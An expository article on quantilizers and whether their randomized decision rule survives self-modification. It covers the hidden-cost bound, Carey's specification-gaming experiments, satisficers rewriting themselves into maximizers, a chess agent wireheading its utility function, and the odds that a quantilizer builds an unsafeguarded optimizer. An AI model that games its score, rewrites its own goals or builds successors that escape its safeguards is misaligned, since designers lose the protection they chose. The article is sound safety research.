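# Whether a quantilizing agent would keep its rule under self-modification

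## What a quantilizer is and what it guarantees

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks good actions, but not necessarily the best one. It starts from a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks those actions by a score and chooses at random from the top tenth, say, or the top hundredth. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. The case for its safety is a short probability calculation that covers only choices made by the quantilizing rule. An agent able to rewrite itself might stop using that rule.

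### Maximizing a flawed score

Decision theory usually describes an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this operation (written "arg max") as the simplest model of optimization, and most other kinds as variants of it.

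Designers have to write down a utility function for the agent, and for most tasks it differs from the one they would want the agent to have. Call the first the agent's stated utility, $U$, and the second its true utility. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that ignores whether its trades cause a crash. Milder cases have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. It also describes simulated walkers that evolved long legs and then fell over, because falling counted as speed.

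Errors like these matter more for a maximizer than for an agent whose choices are unrelated to them, because a maximizer favors actions whose scores are mistakenly high. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a bug in the scoring and gets an absurdly high score. Someone choosing a plan at random will almost certainly miss it, while a maximizer that searches all million will pick it every time. The harder an agent searches, the more likely it is that the plan it picks scored highest because of an error.

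There is some evidence of this from language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that performance got worse once n went above 16 when the preference labels contained 25% noise, about the rate at which human raters disagree. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection pressure grows. The worrying case is a rise followed by a fall, because early success gives no warning of the decline.

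### Taylor's rule

Taylor presented the idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper at AAAI's 2016 *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. MIRI describes it as a way of making "satisficing" precise. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility clears some threshold, but this doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions it will take. Taylor's rule uses a probability distribution to select the action.

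The rule needs three things. The first is the base distribution, $\nu$, the trusted probability distribution over actions. (Taylor writes it $\gamma$ and Carey writes it $D$.) The second is the stated utility, where $U(a)$ stands for the expected stated utility of taking action $a$. The third is the fraction $q$, a number above 0 and at most 1, which fixes how much of the base distribution the agent keeps, counting from the top. Let $M$ be the lowest threshold such that actions scoring above it have a total probability of at most $q$ under $\nu$. The quantilizer then takes action $a$ with probability

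$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \nu(a)/q & \text{if } U(a) > M \\ \text{a share of what is left over} & \text{if } U(a) = M \\ 0 & \text{if } U(a) < M. \end{cases}$$

The middle line covers cases where the cut falls within an action or a group of tied actions. Taylor and Carey order tied actions arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has a tidier formula, in which tied actions share the leftover probability in proportion to their probabilities under $\nu$.

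At $q = 1$ the agent discards no actions and imitates the base distribution $\nu$. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that $\nu$ could produce.

The simplest implementation draws $N$ actions from $\nu$, computes $U$ for each, keeps the best $qN$ and picks one of those at random. With $q = 0.1$ and a thousand draws, the agent keeps a hundred actions and takes one. This works without a formula for $\nu$, as long as the program can sample from it. Each action kept requires about $1/q$ draws, so the computation is easy when $q$ is a tenth and infeasible when $q$ is a billionth.

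Best-of-n is a small-sample version of quantilization. When $N = 1/q$, the shortlist contains only the best draw. Best-of-n also shares the quantilizer's main safety property. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n only returns actions drawn from the base distribution, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how probable the exploit was in that distribution and how many draws it makes.

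### The bound

The hidden cost $c(a)$ of an action is the amount by which its true utility falls short of its stated utility. Nobody knows $c$. If the designers did, they could subtract it from the stated utility and maximize the result. Taylor's guarantee requires only that $c$ is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is tolerable.

The first step of the argument can be read off the definition. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer as it was under $\nu$. Actions above the threshold get exactly that multiple, actions at the threshold get at most that, and the rest get nothing. The second step is to add up the costs:

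$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\nu(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[c].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[c]$ is the average hidden cost under the base distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]$ is the average under the quantilizer. The average hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of drawing from $\nu$ for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

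The cap also holds when the agent uses finite sampling instead of the exact definition. In $N$ draws, action $a$ turns up $N\nu(a)$ times on average. The agent picks one of the $qN$ shortlisted entries at random, so even if every copy of $a$ makes the shortlist, the chance that it picks one is at most $N\nu(a)/(qN) = \nu(a)/q$.

Other rules also respect this cap, including simply drawing from $\nu$, but Taylor's second result is that the quantilizer gets the most stated utility of any rule that does. If a designer forbids any action from becoming more than ten times as likely as under $\nu$, the best-scoring rule gives the top-ranked action all the probability the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This happens when the chosen actions have a total probability of one tenth under $\nu$, so the resulting rule is the 0.1-quantilizer. Any other rule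 under the cap moves some probability from these actions to others that score no higher.

Why cap the ratio, of all things? Because the hidden cost could sit entirely on one action. If a rule makes some action $t$ times as likely as $\nu$ does, and all the cost is there, the rule pays exactly $t$ times the average cost under $\nu$, so no rule can promise better than its largest ratio. If the action is one that $\nu$ never produces, the loss has no limit at all. (The same reasoning, run as a game against an adversary who picks the costs, is one way to derive quantilizing from scratch.)

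This also rules out an obvious alternative, maximizing a weighted sum of the score and closeness to human behaviour. Carey notes that such an agent still settles on a single action. When there are very many actions, each has almost no probability under $\nu$, so the ratio is enormous and the guarantee is useless.

### A hundred actions

For example, suppose there are 100 actions, equally likely under $\nu$, and action $i$ has stated utility $i/100$. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer takes each of actions 91 to 100 with probability 0.1, whereas the maximizer always takes action 100. Now suppose that action 100's true utility is 0.5 lower than its stated utility, and that the stated utilities of the other 99 are accurate.

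| | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average stated utility | 0.505 | 0.955 | 1.00 |
| Average hidden cost | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average true utility | 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.50 |

The quantilizer scores 0.045 lower than the maximizer in stated utility but 0.405 higher in true utility. Its hidden cost is exactly ten times that of the base distribution, the most the bound allows. The maximizer bears the full effect of the error, so its true utility is no higher than that of an agent choosing at random.

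Best-of-10 satisfies the same tenfold cap, but its average stated utility is about 0.914, compared with 0.955 for the quantilizer, because the best of ten random draws is often an action ranked below 91. This difference illustrates Taylor's optimality result.

The quantilizer's advantage depends on the size of the error. The maximizer would do better if the hidden harm from action 100 were less than 0.05. If the harm were more than 5, the quantilizer would do worse than even the base distribution, because it takes action 100 ten times as often and its gain in stated utility no longer outweighs the added harm.

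### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound limits only how much worse than $\nu$ the quantilizer can do, and if $\nu$ is bad, ten times as bad may be very bad. Suppose that in the example every action from 91 to 100 hides a cost of 2. Someone drawing from $\nu$ would choose one of these actions a tenth of the time and average a true utility of 0.305. The quantilizer always chooses one of them and averages −1.045, slightly worse than the maximizer's −1.00. The average hidden cost rises from 0.2 to 2, a tenfold increase that the bound allows. MIRI acknowledges that the approach depends strongly on how designers specify the distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

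Taylor suggests basing $\nu$ on human behaviour, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to perform it. In practice that means using recordings of people or a model trained to imitate them. If a model is used, the bound applies to the trained model, including any odd actions it produces that no person would. A neutral choice, such as all possible strings of keystrokes, doesn't help, because almost all such strings are gibberish. If one in a trillion accomplishes the task, $q$ has to be about one in a trillion before the agent is useful, and the bound is then a trillion times the average hidden cost.

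Choosing $q$ raises a similar problem. In the example, as $q$ falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, average true utility goes from 0.50 to 0.905 and back to 0.50, the same rise and fall that worries people about best-of-n. The best setting is 0.1, but only because the average hidden cost under $\nu$ is 0.005. If the designers had known only that this average was at most 0.02 (such a limit is called an error budget, $\varepsilon$), the setting with the best guaranteed result would have been 0.2. Choosing $q$ well therefore requires a decent estimate of how wrong the score is on average, and whatever makes the score wrong also makes that estimate hard to get.

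The guarantee requires that hidden costs never be negative, which means that no action can be secretly better than its score. Suppose instead that each of the top ten actions hides a cost of 0.9, while each of the other ninety is better than it looks by 0.1. The errors cancel, so the average gap under $\nu$ is zero. Applying the bound anyway would limit the quantilizer's loss to ten times zero, but it loses 0.9 every time. Carey shows that if hidden benefits have a known ceiling, a weaker guarantee survives, lowered by up to $(1-q)/q$ times the ceiling (here nine times 0.1, which is the whole 0.9). If benefits have no ceiling but costs do, then either maximizing or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a ceiling, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. This last case seems to be the realistic one for an agent whose actions have large and distant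 consequences.

### Early tests

The first follow-up work extended quantilization to settings with many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues considered an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold and stays there. They prove that in the simplest version, if 1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most 0.19 per step in the long run, where the maximum reward per step is 1.

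Carey's 2019 study went further and used human demonstrations, in three modified versions of standard test games. In each game the agent received a stated reward that differed from the true one:

- In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley quickly, the stated reward was how far to the right the car was. Carey produced 901 demonstrations by playing the game by hand.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the stated reward was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
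- In Video Pinball the stated reward was the game's own score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for running up points. The 380 demonstrations came from a public dataset.

Carey built a quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by stated reward, keeping the top fraction, and training a neural network to imitate those. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent trained by trial and error to maximize stated reward.

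In all three games, the reinforcement learning agents gamed the score, getting high stated reward but low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger $q$ hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximizing baseline but only partly true of imitation. The results also don't follow the theory, since only Video Pinball met the theorem's condition on hidden costs, yet the quantilizer did best in Hopper. Carey gives two likely reasons for the mismatch. The agents saw only a sample from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated the intended rule.

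These are small experiments with small networks, and they are mainly of historical interest. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that has hosted much of the discussion, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. An advocate of risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

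Carey describes no action in any of the three games that would have changed the agent's own program. The agents could push a car, bend a robot's joints or operate a pinball table, and the procedure that chose among those actions stayed the same throughout.

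## What it means for a decision rule to survive self-modification

An agent that works through a general-purpose computer has more options than Carey's game-playing programs had. It may be able to edit the files that contain its own program, which is self-modification, or write a second program and leave the work to it. Either way, a successor makes the decisions from then on, and the first agent chose how the successor decides.

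Theorists treat self-modification and building new agents as one problem because blocking one leaves the other open. For example, an agent that cannot change its own code can still build another agent with different code. The original agent may keep quantilizing alongside the new one, but this is little reassurance if the new agent takes most of the actions. For a quantilizer, the important question is whether an action is rule-changing, meaning that decisions afterwards no longer follow the original quantilizing rule.

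*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models each action as having two parts, what the agent does to the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is a complete rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to an action. An agent that doesn't modify itself names its current policy again. Ordinary learning therefore doesn't count as self-modification, because a program that plays better after practice is still following one policy, which already covers what to do after practice. Accidental changes to the policy do count, such as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

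### The satisficer's upgrade

The standard test case is the satisficer, the agent that accepts any action whose expected utility clears a threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines one that counts paperclips and has a threshold of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. This sounds much safer than an agent that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but Armstrong argues that the safety would not last if the agent could rewrite itself. The argument rests on an inequality:

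$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer for } U \text{ exists}].$$

A satisficer sometimes settles for less expected utility than a maximizer would get. So if the satisficer has any plan that clears its threshold, it can also clear the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to the new agent. This is easier than carrying out the plan itself if the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong allows one exception, for worlds where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.

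The title is stronger than this argument supports, because the inequality shows only that a satisficer would find the change acceptable, not that it would prefer the change to the other acceptable options. Several readers made this point in the comments, asking why a satisficer already above its threshold would bother to change. One reply was that becoming a maximizer is enough to clear the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not be.

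A commenter called BruceyB then supplied a case in which only the rewrite will do. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because 9 is good enough, so her expected total is half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. Before the toss, then, becoming a maximizer meets her threshold and remaining a satisficer does not. (This assumes that Sally decides one step at a time. If she could settle on a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it, she would have no need to rewrite herself.)

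Some of the objections to Armstrong concern a different agent, one with the limit inside its utility function, so that it counts paperclips only up to nine. If both agents are offered a one in $10^{100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, the expected number is 10, which satisfies Armstrong's agent. The other agent values the gamble at almost nothing and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. But this agent already maximizes a capped score, so there is no question of whether it would become a maximizer. Armstrong and one of the critics eventually agreed that their remaining dispute was about the word "satisficer".

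### Consistency, stability and tiling

Here, an agent approves of a successor if its decision rule would let it build that successor. The agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of a successor with the same rule. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because building another satisficer may well meet its threshold.

Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, would not survive self-modification in Newcomb's problem. An open box contains a thousand dollars, and a reliable predictor puts a million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. The agent chooses after the prediction, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and the closed one is almost certainly empty. If the agent could rewrite itself before the prediction, its own causal reasoning would lead it to become an agent that takes only the closed box.

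Reflective stability is a stronger condition than reflective consistency. In *Reflective stability*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent stable in some regard if, given the choice, it will build only successors that think similarly in that regard. He classes the satisficer as consistent but not stable, because it approves of satisficers but may also approve of maximizers. A paperclip maximizer is stable in its goal, since a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips, but it need not be stable in other regards. For example, it would readily swap its search algorithm for a faster one.

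A goal can survive self-modification without being a good one. A paperclip maximizer would protect its goal, and an agent with a better goal would normally protect its own just as firmly. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for properties that an agent wants to keep in whichever version it already has. Designers have to get such a property right at the start, because the agent's own reflection will not correct it.

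A decision rule tiles if it is preserved through a whole line of successors, not just one. Yudkowsky explains in *Tiling agents theory* that the name comes from the image of identical tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose a satisficer builds a satisficer, which builds another satisficer, which builds a maximizer. Every agent followed its rule, and the first two handovers preserved satisficing, but satisficing did not tile because the third handover produced a maximizer.

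Older work on tiling required agents to prove that their successors' actions were acceptable, and ran into an obstacle from Löb's theorem in logic. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling through trust. One agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it within a particular range of possible modifications, it does not prefer to do so. A property tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones. This definition is more lenient than Yudkowsky's wording. A satisficer comfortably above its threshold has no preference for modifying its successors, so it can meet the trust condition, but its rule still permits it to build a maximizer.

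An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still chooses what it earlier planned to choose. Demski and colleagues illustrate a failure of this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid the \$10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of \$45 (half of \$100 minus half of \$10) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so the agent would plan to pay. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses \$10, and an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse.

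An agent that lacks dynamic consistency has a reason to bind itself in advance, so it will often self-modify. Sally has the same kind of problem. But dynamic consistency doesn't rule out self-modification. A satisficer that chooses a complete plan and follows it exactly is dynamically consistent, even if the plan is to build a maximizer.

### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt and colleagues asked when an agent that can modify itself in any way at any time would make only harmless modifications. They concluded that the agent must take into account how its modified self will behave and must judge the resulting future by its current utility function.

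Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose that the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, so that a score of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Suppose also that ordinary play earns 0.5 per step, for a total of 5, and that after the rewrite, when good moves no longer matter to the agent, play earns 0.1 per step by the original standard, for a total of 1. The agent's choice depends on how it values the future:

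| Way of valuing the future | Utility function used | Behaviour expected after the rewrite | Value of no rewrite | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Unchanged | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Changed | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes it will go on playing as before, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent, which meets both conditions, has a reason to leave the bug alone.

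Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally in the situations that actually arise, as judged by the original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. If the agent switched to a policy that would do worse, keeping its present policy would have had a higher value, so the switch would not have been optimal. Designers therefore don't need to penalize self-modification in the utility function, which could discourage useful modifications such as a faster program with the same behaviour.

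A quantilizer can meet both conditions. It ranks actions by expected stated utility, and that estimate can include what a successor would do, scored by the present $U$. But the theorem also assumes that the agent starts out choosing optimally, which a quantilizer by design does not do, so the proof fails at its first step. A self-modification that slightly lowers stated utility can still fall within the top tenth of actions, and the agent will sometimes choose it.

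The theorem also protects only the effective pursuit of $U$, not the decision rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, because the random trials that help it learn about its surroundings typically lower expected utility. A quantilizer's random choice also lowers stated utility, by 0.045 in the example of the hundred actions, so a quantilizer with a realistic view of the future would rank a maximizing successor above a quantilizing one. An ignorant quantilizer would not see this advantage, but it would also have no reason to avoid the change.

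### What there is to keep

"Keeping the rule" could mean keeping any of several things: the stated utility $U$, the base distribution $\nu$, the fraction $q$, the act of randomizing, or only the guarantee that average hidden cost stays within $1/q$ times its level under $\nu$. A successor can keep some of these and lose the rest. In the earlier example of a hundred actions, where only action 100 hides a cost, the 0.1-quantilizer had an average hidden cost of 0.05 and an average true utility of 0.905. Here are six successors it might build to face the same choice:

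| Successor | What it keeps | Probability of action 100 | Average hidden cost | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | $U$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | $U$, $\nu$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1-quantilizer with a new base distribution | $U$, $q$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin flip between actions 99 and 100 | $U$, randomizing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.745 |
| Best-of-10 | $U$, $\nu$, randomizing, the guarantee | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.866 |
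| Plain draw from $\nu$ | $\nu$, randomizing, the guarantee | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The 0.01-quantilizer is still formally a quantilizer, but its top hundredth contains a single action, so it behaves exactly like the maximizer. The new base distribution in the next row gives action 100 a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 over the remaining actions, so the top tenth contains only action 100. Keeping only $q$ or only $\nu$ therefore doesn't prevent the agent from becoming a maximizer. Demski and colleagues make the general point that a desirable property will rarely tile in isolation, because the argument that it persists relies on other properties of the agent that must also persist.

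Randomizing is also not enough to keep the original guarantee. The coin flip is random, but its hidden cost is five times what the guarantee allows. Keeping the guarantee does require some randomizing in this example. No action's probability may exceed ten times its original 0.01, so the successor has to spread its choice over at least ten actions. But it doesn't have to be a quantilizer, as the last two rows show.

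The guarantee seems the most important thing on the list for a designer who adopted the rule for its safety, but it is awkward to carry over to a successor whose possible actions differ from the original's. A program that controls new machinery can take actions to which $\nu$ gave no probability, and someone has to choose a trusted distribution over them.

### Broad and narrow definitions

In the broad sense, an agent is reflectively stable if it would never want to reason differently. A person with an addiction who pursues a drug while wishing not to want it fails this test, as does a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem.

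Jeremy Gillen, who has written about agents that optimize only mildly, uses a narrower definition. It applies to agents with a safeguard against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. A quantilizer's random choice is one such safeguard. An agent is stable in Gillen's sense if it almost never follows a plan that indirectly avoids its own safeguard, for example by making an optimizer that doesn't randomize.

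The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose a quantilizer replaces the way it forms beliefs but keeps its sampling rule and passes the rule on to everything it builds. It fails the broad test because it wanted to reason differently, but it passes Gillen's. Now suppose a quantilizer that schedules deliveries never edits itself or wants to, but writes a program that searches for the highest-scoring schedule and carries out the result. It passes the broad test if that test covers only whether an agent wants to change its own reasoning, but it fails Gillen's because the safeguard no longer applies to the choice of schedule.

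The delivery case is more worrying because it requires nothing unusual. Gillen observes that the default way to accomplish a difficult task involves creating new optimization procedures, which by default lack the original's protection. The narrow definition therefore fits the purpose of a quantilizer better. It leaves open how capable a program must be to count as an optimizer, though a spreadsheet that sorts a column presumably doesn't qualify.

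### Preferring a change and making it

Gillen's definition concerns how often an agent follows a certain kind of plan, whereas the broad definition concerns what the agent would prefer. The difference hardly matters for a maximizer, which does whatever it ranks highest. Demski and colleagues prove, under assumptions about fair environments and coordination between the agent's own choices, that certain expected-utility maximizers never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents might still do so, but only when modifying and not modifying rank equally.

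A quantilizer may be unlikely to take the action it most prefers, even when that action determines whether it keeps its rule. Suppose that, of the hundred actions, only action 100 would turn the agent into a maximizer. The 0.1-quantilizer ranks this action highest but takes it with probability 0.1. Now suppose instead that action 100 leaves the rule intact and that actions 91 to 99 are nine different ways of building a maximizer. The agent then gives up its rule with probability 0.9, although the action it ranks highest would keep it.

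We could therefore prove that a quantilizer does not prefer to change its rule and still know little about whether it will. The probability that it does depends on how common rule-changing actions are under $\nu$ and on how many of them rank in the top fraction. If their total probability under $\nu$ is one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking one of them in each choice, however highly it ranks them.

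## Would a quantilizer choose to become a maximizer?

There is a standard objection to quantilizers, and it applies to any agent that chooses at random. Once the agent can rewrite itself, it will notice that randomizing costs it utility and will get rid of the randomness. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent scores each action by its expected stated utility, including the effects of any successors it creates.
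2. By this score, a random mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it, and it is worse unless all the actions tie.
3. Becoming a maximizer therefore scores higher than continuing to quantilize.
4. An agent that can rewrite itself makes whichever change scores highest.

If this argument against quantilizers is right, it would also rule out agents that imitate people by sampling from a model of their behaviour, and agents that pick at random from several promising plans.

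### The case for instability

The claim about mixtures takes one line of algebra. Let $\mu$ be any probability distribution over actions, and let $U^*$ be the highest stated utility available. By drawing from $\mu$ instead of taking the best action, the agent gives up

$$U^* - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U] = \sum_a \mu(a)\,\bigl(U^* - U(a)\bigr).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the total is zero only if every action that $\mu$ could produce scores $U^*$. In the example of a hundred actions, the total is the 0.045 gap between the 0.1-quantilizer and the maximizer.

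Now suppose the agent first decides what kind of successor will face the hundred actions. "Keep quantilizing" scores 0.955 and "become a maximizer" scores 1.00, so becoming a maximizer ranks higher. If the rewrite itself lowered the score by 0.05, becoming a maximizer would score 0.95 and rank lower. But that penalty applies only once, while the gain recurs at every later choice. If the successor faces the hundred actions twice, the maximizer is already ahead, at 1.95 to 1.91.

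The remaining step is from ranking a change highest to making it, and some general arguments support it. Steve Omohundro made the one that Everitt and colleagues set out to formalize. He argued in 2008 that any intelligent system will tend to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also pursue it. This gives a quantilizer a reason to preserve the stated utility $U$, but not the fraction $q$ or the base distribution $\nu$, and a successor that pursued $U$ harder would seem to serve the goal better.

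*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) claims more broadly that any goal other than a utility function is unstable, because an agent with such a goal will try to change it. The claim covers quantilizers, since "take something from the top tenth" is not a utility function. Armstrong and Levinstein were generalizing from a problem with an AI they were designing, which pursues an ordinary goal but subtracts a penalty for changing the world too much. The AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, and they worried about what would happen if it altered the part of itself that makes those estimates.

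Armstrong and Levinstein cite Omohundro for this and don't prove it. They add the qualification that if even one utility function is unstable, almost all are, because mixing a stable one with an unstable one gives an unstable result. But they expect nearly all the utility functions anyone would naturally think of to be stable.

Demski and Garrabrant make the more cautious claim that quantilization is unlikely to tile, since a quantilizing agent has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. The agent may also have no special reason to abandon the algorithm. Nobody can count on the algorithm lasting, then, but it might last if the actions that would end it are rare.

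### From ranking to choosing

A quantilizer takes the highest-ranking action only by chance. The last step of the argument describes a maximizer, so applying it to a quantilizer that is choosing its own program assumes the conclusion.

How likely is it to change its rule, then? Let $m$ be the total probability of rule-changing actions under $\nu$. The cap of $1/q$ on each action carries over to the whole group, so the agent takes one of them with probability at most $\min(1, m/q)$. Suppose that rule-changing actions make up one in 100,000 under $\nu$, so that $m = 0.00001$, and that $q = 0.01$. Even if every one of them ranks above every other action, the agent takes one with probability 0.001. The other 999 times in a thousand, it takes an action that scores lower and leaves its rule alone. (This is the risk in one choice, and an agent that chooses many times runs it repeatedly.)

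A quantilizer uses stated utilities only to rank actions, so if "become a maximizer" already ranks first, raising its score from 1.00 to a million doesn't change the probability of choosing it. For an agent that traded off utility against closeness to $\nu$, a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for doing something unusual.

The limit is only reassuring when $m$ is much smaller than $q$. Suppose that half of the actions under $\nu$ change the rule, and that $q = 0.5$, a very mild quantilizer that never makes any action more than twice as likely as it is under $\nu$. If the rule-changing actions score higher than the others, they fill the top half of the ranking, and the agent always changes its rule. They probably would score higher, because a 0.5-quantilizer facing the hundred actions averages 0.755, while a maximizing successor averages 1.00.

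In general, if rule-changing actions rank highest, the agent is certain to take one whenever $m$ is at least $q$. Choosing a smaller $q$ to get more out of the agent therefore makes its rule more fragile:

| Fraction $q$ | Highest chance of a rule change if $m$ = 0.00001 | Highest chance if $m$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1 |

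Designers can't simply keep $q$ large, because a hard task requires a small one. The risk on such a task depends on the share of rule-changing plans among the successful ones. If only one plan in a million under $\nu$ works, the agent needs a $q$ of about one in a million, and it then chooses among the working plans in proportion to their probabilities under $\nu$. If nine tenths of that probability belongs to plans that involve building a maximizer, the agent will build one nine times out of ten, even though those working plans make up less than one in a million overall.

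### The difference from a satisficer

According to Yudkowsky's article *Mild optimization*, becoming a maximizer is as good as any other acceptable plan for a satisficer, but a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". He says the same about a policy that builds a more powerful optimizer somewhere else.

This wording is odd if "happy" refers to stated utility, because the quantilizer scores the rewrite higher than staying as it is. But it is a fair description of how the two agents choose. A satisficer might be certain to take the upgrade or certain not to, whereas a quantilizer is still fairly unlikely to take an upgrade that was rare under $\nu$.

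Yudkowsky also points out that quantilizing is what an expected-utility maximizer would do if it faced an adversary who could make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, provided that those outcomes were improbable to begin with. If the agent aimed at a single improbable outcome, the adversary could spoil it, so the agent does better to spread its choice over a range of good outcomes. An agent that reasoned this way would have a reason to keep randomizing that the comparison of 0.955 with 1.00 leaves out. A program that merely ranks actions by $U$ and samples from the top doesn't have that reason. The adversary is described mathematically by infrafunctions, which score a distribution over actions by its worst case and belong to a different account of what the agent is trying to do.

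Even so, Yudkowsky describes quantilizing only as possible "incremental progress" towards an agent that optimizes mildly and stays that way. He regards self-replacement as the central unsolved problem. An agent told to avoid unreasonable effort could see becoming a maximizer as the lazy option, because it may be easy and it gets the task done. He compares this to a very intelligent person who can't be bothered to do a job and builds an AI to do it, because that takes only limited work.

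### If the average error is small

Gillen argues that an ordinary quantilizer is stable, assuming the average gap between stated and true utility under $\nu$ stays within an error budget $\varepsilon$. In the simplest version of the argument, the agent samples a whole policy once and then follows it, and the utilities count everything that results, including the actions of anything the agent builds.

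Consider the policies that build a harmful optimizer, and suppose that each of them has a hidden cost of at least $h$. If their total probability under $\nu$ is $p$, they contribute at least $p \times h$ to the average gap. This can't exceed the budget, so

$$p \le \frac{\varepsilon}{h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(\text{harmful optimizer}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{qh}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $h = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, these policies make up at most 0.2% of $\nu$, and the quantilizer follows one of them at most 2% of the time. If the optimizers were a hundred times as harmful, they would have to be a hundred times as rare. So a quantilizer would often build something terrible only if the budget was wrong.

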